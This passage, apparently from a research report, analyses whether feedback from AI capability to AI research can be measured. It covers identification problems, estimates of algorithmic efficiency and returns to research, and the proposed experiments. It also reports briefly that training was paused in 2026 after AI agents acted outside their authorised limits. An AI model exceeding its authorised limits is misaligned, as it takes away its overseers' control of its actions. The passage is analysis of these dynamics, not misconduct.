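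A slow loop can determine whether progress accelerates even if it has little effect at first. The two members of the earlier matrix with 0.6 on the diagonal could be software and chip design, each passing on gains once per development cycle. If both cycles last six months, a lead eventually grows by about 10% a year. If chip design takes two years instead, the lead grows by less than 4% a year. Until the first better chips arrive, each software gain produces only 0.6 times as much in the next cycle, so any early gain fades.

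Laboratories can sometimes avoid the wait for new chips by moving existing ones from one use to another. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. No factory could have expanded that quickly. But a share of a fixed total cannot grow 100-fold once it has passed 1%, so further growth at that speed would need new chips.

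### Power, chips and finance

Burtsev models the physical limit as a cap on the systems that a company can deploy. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times the compute of AGI and that physical capacity grows by 0.25 log points a year, or 28%. In the scenario above without a network, superintelligence would follow AGI by 11.8 years if hardware were unlimited. Any delay beyond that depends on how much compute the company has when its software reaches the AGI level. If it has eight times what AGI requires, hardware causes no delay. If it has twice what AGI requires, his formulas imply that superintelligence arrives nearly four years late. If it has three-quarters of what AGI requires, AGI itself arrives about a year late and superintelligence nearly eight years late.

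Capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, much faster than Burtsev assumes. At that rate, the company that starts with twice the compute it needs for AGI would never hit the limit in this scenario. Hardware matters more when software improves quickly. In his fastest scenario, superintelligence follows AGI after 0.45 years, and even at today's rate capacity would grow only 1.7-fold in that time. The same company would have to wait about 3.3 years for enough chips.

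Recent growth in capacity may also be hard to sustain. Cunningham and colleagues name power, capital and the size of the economy as possible constraints. For example, if AI investment starts at 1% of an economy's output and triples every year while output barely grows, it reaches about 80% of output after four years. Long before then, investment growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, unless AI made the economy grow much faster.

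Funding does not guarantee that data centres get built either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years. Restrictions on releasing models would weaken the loop by reducing revenue. A laboratory that cannot sell its best system may still use it for research, but it earns less to spend on next-generation chips.

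## Why past trends do not identify the feedback

The numbers of researchers and chips have grown quickly for years, as have revenue and capability. A strong feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would a one-way chain driven by fast-growing outside inputs. This is an identification problem, so even unlimited data of the usual kind might not determine how strong the loop is.

### Simultaneity bias

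The earlier two-equation example shows the basic difficulty. Research is r = 0.4c + u and capability is c = 0.5r + v. Suppose an analyst observes r and c at a thousand companies but cannot see the shocks u and v. She wants the effect of research on capability, which is 0.5, so she regresses capability on research. The coefficient is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of research. If the shocks are independent and equally variable, it comes to

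(0.5 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.4²) = 0.9 / 1.16 ≈ 0.78

This estimate is 55% too high. A lucky training run makes a company's AI more capable, and the better AI then helps the company do more research, so companies with lucky runs tend to have both more capable AI and more research. The regression counts luck's effect on capability as an effect of research. Economists call this error simultaneity bias, and adding more companies to the data would not reduce it.

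The size of the bias depends on why companies differ. The regression would give the true value of 0.5 if they differed only in their research grants (u), but 2.5 if they differed only in their luck with training runs (v). The 2.5 is 1/0.4, the reciprocal of the coefficient in the feedback equation.

The analyst cannot detect the error from her data either. She has three relevant numbers (the variance of research, the variance of capability and their covariance), but the model has four unknowns (two coefficients and two shock variances). A one-way chain with no feedback and a coefficient of 0.78 reproduces all three numbers exactly.

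An instrument can solve this. Suppose a foundation awards research grants by lottery, each large enough to raise the winner's research by 1% before any feedback. On average, winners then have 1.25% more research and 0.625% more capability than losers. Dividing 0.625 by 1.25 gives 0.5, the true effect of research on capability.

But the lottery measures the effect of research on capability, not the feedback. To measure the feedback, the analyst needs something that shifts capability from outside, such as training runs that fail because of faulty hardware. A random 1% shock to capability eventually changes capability by 1.25% and research by 0.5%, so the estimated feedback is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

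Each instrument must affect the outcome only through the variable it is meant to shift. If lottery winners spend part of the money on training chips, which add 0.2% to capability directly, research rises by 1.35% and capability by 0.875%. The estimated effect of research on capability is then 0.875/1.35, or about 0.65, instead of 0.5.

Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument using unusually good data on the development of the open-source chess engine Stockfish. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. More testing was associated with faster progress, but developers may test more when the work looks promising, which could bias the estimated effect of testing in either direction. Erdil and colleagues found no instrument that had enough data and was clearly more credible than assuming that testing effort was exogenous.

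### Common trends

Quantities that grow together are hard to separate even without feedback. Under the Jones law, a regression would estimate λ and β from

log g_A = constant + λ log R − β log A

If research effort R and algorithmic efficiency A both triple every year, log R and log A rise at the same rate and g_A is constant. Any equal values of λ and β then fit the data perfectly. The analyst can infer that r = λ/β = 1, but not whether both exponents are 0.4 or both are 1.

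A nearly perfect correlation is almost as bad as a perfect one. For estimating the exponents separately, n observations with correlation ρ give only about as much information as n × (1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones. Erdil and colleagues apply this rule to American productivity and the number of American researchers from 1948 to 2014. The correlation is 0.974, so about 67 yearly observations give as much information as about 3 uncorrelated ones, and frontier AI has a much shorter history.

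It's also hard to separate the effects of algorithms and training compute on capability. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, researchers usually estimate A as a residual, attributing to algorithms whatever capability gain they don't expect from the extra compute. Any error in the estimated effect of compute therefore becomes an error in A.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, models capability as k log F + b, where F is training compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. Fitting k to all models at once would overstate it, because later models had both more compute and better algorithms. To try to avoid this problem, the paper compares models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each built with a single training recipe.

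For the LLaMA 2 family, k was 0.20, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. For the LLaMA 3.1 family, k was 0.12, which implies a 20-fold fall each year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The comparison removes one source of bias, but four models per family are too few for a precise estimate.

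### Equivalent histories

Suppose that efficiency, A, and the measured research inputs (people and experimental compute) both grow by 1.1 log points a year. If AI contributes nothing to research, r is 1.1/1.1 = 1. If AI adds an unmeasured 0.55 log points a year, research effort grows by 1.65, and r is 1.1/1.65, or about 0.67. Researchers, chips and efficiency are the same every year in both cases, so data on them can't be used to tell which value of r is correct.

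Many other histories fit the same series:

| AI's unmeasured addition to effort growth | Growth of total research effort | Returns to research (r) | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1.65 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.20 | 3.30 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

On a balanced growth path, the loop gain equals AI's share of the growth in research effort, so steady growth is compatible with any loop gain from 0 to just below 1.

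Periods in which hiring or chip purchases change speed would not necessarily help. Let N stand for the measured inputs and suppose that total research effort is N × A^φ, where φ is the strength of the feedback. The Jones law then becomes

g_A = δ × N^λ × A^(−(β − λφ))

Data on N and A can identify λ and the combination β − λφ, but not β and φ separately. We therefore cannot use these data to distinguish constant feedback from ideas getting harder to find more slowly. If λ and β are both 0.4 and there is no feedback (φ = 0), the combination is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if λ is 0.4, β is 0.6 and φ is 0.5. These two cases, shown in the first two rows of the table, give the same efficiency in every year, whatever happens to hiring and chip purchases.

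The two cases also imply the same future as long as φ stays constant, but they diverge when AI takes on more of the research. If AI takes over all of it and φ rises to 1, with chips held fixed, the combination falls to 0 in the first case and progress continues at a constant rate. In the second case, the combination falls only to 0.2, so growth slows by 37% with each tenfold gain in A. An analyst who overlooks AI's past contribution will therefore overestimate both r and the chance that full automation accelerates progress.

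Cunningham and colleagues use the first reading, with r at about 1. They argue that AI's share of research spending was probably still low and that their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024. This reading is reasonable for the years before coding agents, but much less safe for 2026. OpenAI reported that coding inference, as a share of its research compute, rose 100-fold in six months, a rate of 9.2 log points a year. At that rate, inference would add 0.55 log points a year to research effort even if it made up only 6% of research spending.

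### Tests based on timing

Because causes come before effects, an analyst might try to use timing to identify the feedback. The economist Clive Granger proposed a test that does this in 1969. The analyst first predicts this year's research from past research, then predicts it again using past capability as well. If the second prediction is better by more than chance would explain, capability "Granger-causes" research. She then repeats the test to see whether research Granger-causes capability.

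This test works in ideal conditions. In the delayed version of the two-equation example, with new and unrelated shocks each period, past capability has a coefficient of 0.4, compared with zero in a one-way chain. But the test only shows that one series helps to predict another, and in AI research that can happen for several reasons besides a causal effect.

Poor measurement can make the test find feedback where there is none. Suppose there is no feedback, but research effort changes slowly, so that 80% of any deviation from trend remains a year later. Suppose also that half the variance of measured effort is error, and half the variance of capability comes from things other than research. Last year's capility then serves as a second measure of last year's effort, so it helps predict this year's effort. With enough data, the test gives last year's capability a coefficient of 0.53, although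 the true feedback is zero.

There are also very few model generations. Yearly data from 2019 to 2026 give eight observations. A test that uses the previous two years of both series loses the first two observations and must estimate five coefficients from the remaining six. Quarterly data add less than they seem to, because a company's best model may stay the same for several quarters.

Release delays can make research appear to speed up before capability rises. This happens if a laboratory's staff start using a new model in January but the rise in capability is recorded only when the public gets the model in June. Delays also affect estimates of the capability trend. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR's recent figure for the benchmark trend at Anthropic was higher than Anthropic's own, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models.

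Investors who expect better models can also invest before capability improves. A Granger test would then indicate that influence runs only from investment to capability, even if evidence of rising capability persuaded the investors to invest.

### The break of 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice the rate of about 8 points a year in the two years before. It warns, though, that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizon accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024.

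The faster rate has stayed constant. According to Epoch AI, the frontier of the index rose linearly by 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

Feedback from AI to research is a poor explanation for this break. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in February 2025, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero. Feedback also tends to build gradually. In the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.5, growth took five years to rise by 80%, whereas the index's growth rate rose by 90% and then stayed flat for two years. This second argument is weaker than the one from timing because it depends on the index's scale.

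Reasoning models are a better explanation of the evidence. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first in September 2024. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models advanced by only 6 points a year.

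In another analysis, Epoch AI compared several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fitted break comes five months before the first reasoning model, but a sudden jump in the index when that model came out may explain the early date. A trend line that bends without a gap can fit such a jump only by bending earlier. If the pace rose from 8 to 14 points a year in September 2024 and the index also jumped by 2.5 points, the two trend lines would cross in April. There is evidence of such a jump. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the frontier rose by 0.21 in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 0.35 in the next three months to o1-mini,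 one of the first reasoning models.

Extra training compute is unlikely to explain the whole break. The index rises about 6.5 points per log point of effective compute, so an additional 7 points a year requires the annual growth factor of effective compute to be about 2.9 times as large as before. If training compute alone supplied this, it would have to grow about 13-fold a year instead of about 4.5-fold. The stock of chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that used 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 would need more than its entire stock for them after two years. Compute may still have contributed in another form, since reasoning models also use more inference compute for each answer.

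However, reasoning models and feedback partly overlap as explanations. Ho and colleagues think many recent models probably learned partly from synthetic data, which older models generate. This is feedback through data, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how large it is.

The agreement between the index and METR's horizon is also weaker confirmation than it seems. METR tests software and related skills, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If reasoning models improved most at tasks like these, both measures would exaggerate the acceleration in AI's general usefulness.

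### Detecting the next acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method would detect a future acceleration. They simulated models whose capability suddenly began to improve twice as fast, along with noisy scores on benchmarks of rising difficulty. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it.

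With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without any acceleration, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If a real doubling had a 10% chance of occurring in a given window and the method never missed one, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag periods for further investigation.

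On the historical data, the method placed the break in April 2024, with a slope 1.95 times as steep afterwards. This is just below the method's twofold threshold, so a break that Epoch AI now treats as a major change would not have counted as a detection. Even a certain detection would not identify the cause, because the method measures only the speed of progress.

### Candidate instruments

An outside event that changed one part of the loop could help researchers separate the effect of AI capability on research progress from the effect of research progress on capability. None of the evidence Cunningham and colleagues collected in September 2026 uses export controls, supply delays or training pauses in this way. Whitfill and Wu used local pay levels as a source of outside variation, but they were estimating how easily compute replaces labour, not how strong the feedback is.

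The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are a possible natural experiment because Chinese laboratories did not choose them, but a comparison of Chinese and American laboratories could at best measure the effect of compute as a whole on capability. Laboratories use the same chips for experiments, training and research inference, so the controls affect capability directly as well as through research. Chinese laboratories can also stockpile chips or rent them abroad, and they still learn from research published elsewhere.

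Supply delays are closer to random, since a fault at a chip factory does not depend on how promising a customer's research is. Suppose a three-month delay leaves a laboratory with 26% less compute than planned for a year. If λ is 0.4 and compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, the flow of algorithmic improvements falls by about 8%, which lowers Epoch AI's index by about half a point by the end of the year. That is small compared with Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for o1-mini alone, which is about five points wide. Having 26% less training compute would also lower the index directly by nearly two points, which would obscure the smaller effect through research.

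The training pauses of 2026 fail as an instrument for a different reason. OpenAI paused training because its AI agents had acted outside their authorised limits. If more capable models are more likely to cause such incidents, pauses will tend to occur when capability is unusually high. Suppose that in the two-equation example a pause lowers research by 1% before any feedback, and that the model which triggered it was 0.5% more capable than expected. Research then ends up 1% lower and capability is unchanged, so the estimated effect of research on capability is zero instead of 0.5.

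All three candidates change inputs to research or training, so even a perfect version would mainly show how those inputs affect AI. Measuring the feedback requires an outside change in the AI that researchers use. An outage that cut off some teams' coding agents would come closer, but it would probably last only hours or days, which is too short for most research results to appear.

### Experiments inside laboratories

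Laboratories could create the variation themselves. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithmic improvements they find. Because chance determines the budgets, they do not depend on how promising each researcher's project is.

Small differences in compute budgets would make it hard to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, doubling compute alone raises research effort by 33% if they are strong complements (σ = 0.5) and by 41% if σ is 1. With ten times the compute, effort rises 1.8-fold and 3.2-fold respectively. Suppose that output is proportional to effort and varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.5 log points. At conventional levels of significance and power, telling the two cases apart would take more than 1,100 teams per group with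 doubled budgets, but only about 13 with tenfold budgets.

Tenfold budgets are expensive, especially for experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, so giving 13 researchers ten times that amount for 60 working days would still cost about $19 million at list prices.

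Randomising compute budgets would show how far compute limits research, which is only one part of the loop. To measure the feedback itself, a laboratory would have to give some teams, chosen at random, a better AI model than others. Cunningham and colleagues would like a trial like this to measure how much research productivity rises with capability. But teams in one company share discoveries, so those with the weaker model would also benefit from the stronger one, and the trial would understate the effect.

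Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how much progress comes from data. Researchers could train old algorithms on new data and new algorithms on old data and compare the gains. If most progress came from better data, they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely, although AI might learn to improve data too.

They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The result matters for the other experiments too, because few organisations can afford to run them at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Over four years, those rates compound to about 5-fold and 39-fold. An experiment with small models could therefore miss most of the progress at frontier scale.

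Individual discoveries pose the same problem if the largest advances take a lot of compute to validate, which is what Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found. A laboratory could test each promising idea at 10, 100 and 1,000 times its original scale to see how the benefit changes, but the largest run would use about 90% of the compute. Ho and Whitfill accept that only a few organisations could test ideas at the frontier, because each test needs a frontier training run.

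## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Without experiments like these, researchers have to estimate the returns to research, r, from historical trends. On a balanced growth path, r equals g_A/g_R. If research effort triples every year, r is 1 when efficiency also triples and 2.1 when it rises tenfold. Published estimates of efficiency growth include threefold and tenfold a year, and research effort is no easier to measure.

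### Efficiency as a remainder

Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency are residuals, meaning the part of capability growth that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this method to the way economists measure technology. The simplest version assumes that C = A × T, where C is capability in suitable units, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If capability rises 12-fold while training compute rises fourfold, this version attributes the remaining factor of three to better algorithms.

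Anson Ho and colleagues applied this idea to 230 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Of these, 103 were Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and most of the others were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the amount of training data and the model's date. The formula includes the date so that efficiency can grow exponentially over time.

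"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so algorithmic efficiency, A, rose nearly threefold a year. The original 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or growth in A of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With updated data, the interval for growth is 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

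The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Ho collected later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include one by Aaron Scher, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one from the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, by Ho, Denain and colleagues. The last row of the table gives Ho's overall judgement.

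| Estimate | Coverage | Gain in efficiency per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
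| Ho's judgement | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Method explains some of the spread. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried three methods, which gave 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold.

Estimates also differ because the older ones leave out most of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally put progress in post-training at threefold a year, without giving its reasoning. If that were right, and pretraining also improved threefold a year, the combined gain would be ninefold a year. But developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend.

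Estimates also differ in whether they follow a fixed level of performance or the frontier. The fixed-level method measures how fast training compute falls among models that reach a chosen level. With only a few models per level, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold reduction over a full year gives an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold.

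Small models can also reach an old performance level with little compute by learning from a larger model's output, a technique known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model BERT with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But distillation would not have helped the developer train a better model than BERT with BERT's compute, so estimates based on a fixed performance level can exceed the progress available at the frontier.

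Efficiency in running a model can also improve at a different rate from efficiency in training it. Forethought cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running a model of fixed performance halved every 3.6 months from November 2021, or fell tenfold each year. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins account for part of that fall. Forethought settles on an estimate that both kinds of efficiency double every six months, or quadruple each year.

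All these estimates imply fast progress, and a simple comparison supports that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. But the higher estimates are hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at tenfold a year its methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

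### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the estimated gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers, changing one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

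The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network) to Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold improvement when they made all the changes at once. Adding innovations from other studies still left the total for small models below 100-fold.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a moderate error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. By contrast, a modern Transformer and one without the main improvements made since 2017 benefited about equally from extra compute.

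Their second scale-dependent change is a correction to an influential rule of thumb from 2020, which was that developers should put most of their extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, DeepMind found with its Chinchilla model that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older rule reduces efficiency only slightly in small runs but more in large ones.

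At 2023 compute levels, these results account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, together 88% of the gain on a log scale. Everything else contributes a factor of about 2.6. The 2024 study attributed about a fifth of all progress to the Transformer, but noted that the share could be higher if the design made it easier to use more compute.

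Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new ideas. Epoch AI estimates that the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM is 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If the gap keeps widening at that rate while training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, an unchanged Transformer gains about 1.8-fold a year relative to the LSTM but nothing relative to an earlier Transformer.

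Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence that C = A × T is wrong as conclusive. The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from runs of at most about 10^18 operations to runs of 10^23. Their figure for Chinchilla assumes that developers had followed the older advice, and for many models nobody knows whether they did. They also leave post-training and better data out of the total. Ho points out that capability rose over the past year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms don't explain well.

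### What happens if compute stops growing

The example from Cunningham and colleagues, C = min(A, T) × T, shows how scale dependence could distort an estimate of r. Suppose researchers raise A to 1,000 and then stop, while training compute T grows fourfold a year, from 10 to 40 to 160. Capability C goes from 100 to 1,600 to 25,600. An analyst who assumes C = A × T divides capability by compute and gets 10, 40 and 160. She concludes that algorithms are improving fourfold a year, although research has stopped.

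If training compute then stays at 160, capability does not rise even when AI researchers double A to 2,000. The analyst would have predicted rapid progress, because she estimated r from years when compute was growing.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that this bias towards large runs may only reflect what developers looked for while compute was growing. Academic laboratories already do some work on getting more out of small runs, and an AI system with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to do much more.

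The results of Gundlach and colleagues can't refute this. They found that improvements independent of scale add up to less than tenfold, but researchers made those improvements while compute was growing quickly. Ho is sceptical because, if innovations that greatly improve models without more compute were easy to find, he would expect someone to have found them already. But he accepts that a very large number of excellent AI researchers might succeed where people have not.

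### Measuring research effort

Headcount is the simplest measure of research effort. Ho and Whitfill find that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year from late 2022. Efficiency grew by 1.10 log points a year, and dividing this by headcount growth alone gives an r of 1.29.

But researchers also use far more compute than they did, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew by 1.3 log points a year. They weight labor and compute by cost, which is appropriate if the company spends each extra dollar where it helps research most. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total for the two. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises this to about 75%. With a compute share of 67%, effort grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year, and r is 0.96. As the compute share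 rises from 59% to 75%, r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93.

Prices affect the estimate more. Ho and Whitfill take the growth figure of 1.3 from OpenAI's annual spending on compute. If that spending is in dollars and the price of compute fell by 0.3 log points a year, the amount of compute grew by 1.6, effort grew by 1.35, and r is 0.81. An analyst could instead subtract price growth from the growth in total research spending, but Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper but wages don't fall.

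It's also unclear whose research to count. OpenAI's models rely on ideas from universities and from other parts of AI. For example, many language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on image recognition. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, narrow measures of effort can grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. Ho and Whitfill think adding academic research would probably lower the growth of effort and so raise r.

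Studies often count papers instead of researchers because databases list papers by field and year. These counts omit engineers who train models but don't publish, and laboratories have kept more of their work secret as its value has risen. Even a carefully chosen measure of research effort may not help much. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases, no measure fits the data significantly better than assuming that research has no effect.

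### Published estimates

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) made the best-known estimates outside AI. They calculated r by dividing the growth rate of an output, such as productivity, by the growth rate of the research behind it. For the American economy they found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. Bloom and colleagues left out some promising cases, including the falling price of light, because they couldn't work out which research had contributed.

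The best data on software come from the chess engine Stockfish, whose developers measure how much each update improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have given the older version the same improvement. Their statistical model allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate just over one standard error below 1.

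For other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years. They counted people who had written relevant papers and used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. Epoch AI describes this as an update on a single data point, so the result depends heavily on the starting range. The measure of output also differs between fields. The computer vision figure concerns training compute, while the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a system needs to learn a task.

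Ho and Whitfill used the same method with counts of papers and added language models. Forethought's range draws on the earlier estimates and on a preliminary Epoch AI analysis in which r was at least as high for language models as for vision.

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | American economy | Research input | 0.32 | 0.25 in Epoch AI's replication |
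| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Tests run | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | Wide |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 (90%) |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Wide |
| Erdil and colleagues | Logic problem solvers | Authors | 3.5 | Wide |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
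| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill's growth rates | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | Not estimated |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Laboratory staff and chips | 1 | Not estimated |
| Forethought | AI software | Mixed evidence | 1–4 | Judgement |

For language models, the estimate of r is 1.89 using papers as the measure of research effort and 0.96 using OpenAI's inputs, mainly because the number of papers grew more slowly than the company did. The 90% interval for the higher estimate lies entirely above 1, but it covers only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that papers are a poor measure of effort. Some of Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ are also above 1, which implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress. They consider this unrealistic but hope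 that their estimates of r are still reasonably accurate.

### The direction of the errors

Omitting something from the numerator or the denominator can raise or lower r. The table starts from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI and corrects one omission at a time. The size of each correction is illustrative.

| Correction | Growth of efficiency | Growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
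| AI added 0.55 a year to the growth of effort | 1.10 | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| Larger training runs produced 0.59 of the efficiency growth | 0.51 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| Purchased data produced a third of the efficiency growth | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| Post-training raised efficiency growth to tenfold a year | 2.30 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| Slower-growing academic research also contributed | 1.10 | 0.80 | 1.38 |

Leaving out experimental compute makes r too high, since compute has grown faster than staff. Leaving out help from AI has the same effect.

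Gains from better data are harder to account for. Developers now train on heavily filtered text rather than raw web pages, much of it written by other models for specific tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. If an analyst counts the resulting gains as algorithmic progress but leaves this spending out of research effort, the estimate of r will usually be too high. Training on data that resemble the tests also raises scores more than it improves performance in ordinary use. But if AI systems can produce better data themselves, the gains could continue when research is automated, so subtracting them would understate what AI can do.

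The ratio g_A/g_R also assumes balanced growth, which fits poorly when research effort is accelerating. Suppose λ and β are both 0.4, so the true r is 1, and the growth of effort suddenly doubles from 0.55 to 1.10 log points a year. Two years later, efficiency is growing by only 0.78 log points a year, and the ratio puts r at 0.71. Estimates of r from recent data could therefore be too low if coding agents have sharply increased research effort.

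### How much the estimates can support

The evidence suggests that returns to research are higher in software than in the economy as a whole, where r is about 0.3. The evidence doesn't establish whether r for AI research is above or below 1. The chess data and the OpenAI inputs give values slightly below 1, while estimates based on papers and authors are mostly above it. Changing one doubtful assumption moves the OpenAI estimate from 0.96 to 0.44 or 2.

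Ho sees faster software progress as a reason to raise estimates of r several-fold, and scale dependence as a reason to lower them. On balance, he thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but still possible. The need for experimental compute further weakens the case for an explosion. With σ at 1 and a compute weight of two-thirds, even an r of 1.89 falls to an effective 0.63.

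All these estimates come from periods when research effort grew by at most a few-fold a year, but automation could increase it by orders of magnitude much faster. Under the Jones law, enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, although real experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current state of the software limits the progress that extra effort can produce at once. Historical values of r contain no information about that limit. In a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could delay an explosion even with millions of AI researchers.

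The amount of help from AI needed for self-sustaining acceleration is also uncertain, because it depends on r. The threshold of about 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes an r of 1. The threshold would be about 8% if r were 2 and about 31% if r were 0.5.

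## Estimates of how much AI speeds up research

Nobody has directly measured how much research effort a gain in AI capability adds. Researchers have timed programmers with and without AI, counted the code they produce and asked them how much AI helps. These results need converting before anyone can compare them with the threshold.

### What has to be measured

The missing number is ε_RC, the elasticity of research effort to capability. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. ε_RC is therefore roughly the proportional increase in total research effort when a laboratory's AI gains one index point and its staff, experimental compute and inference compute stay the same.

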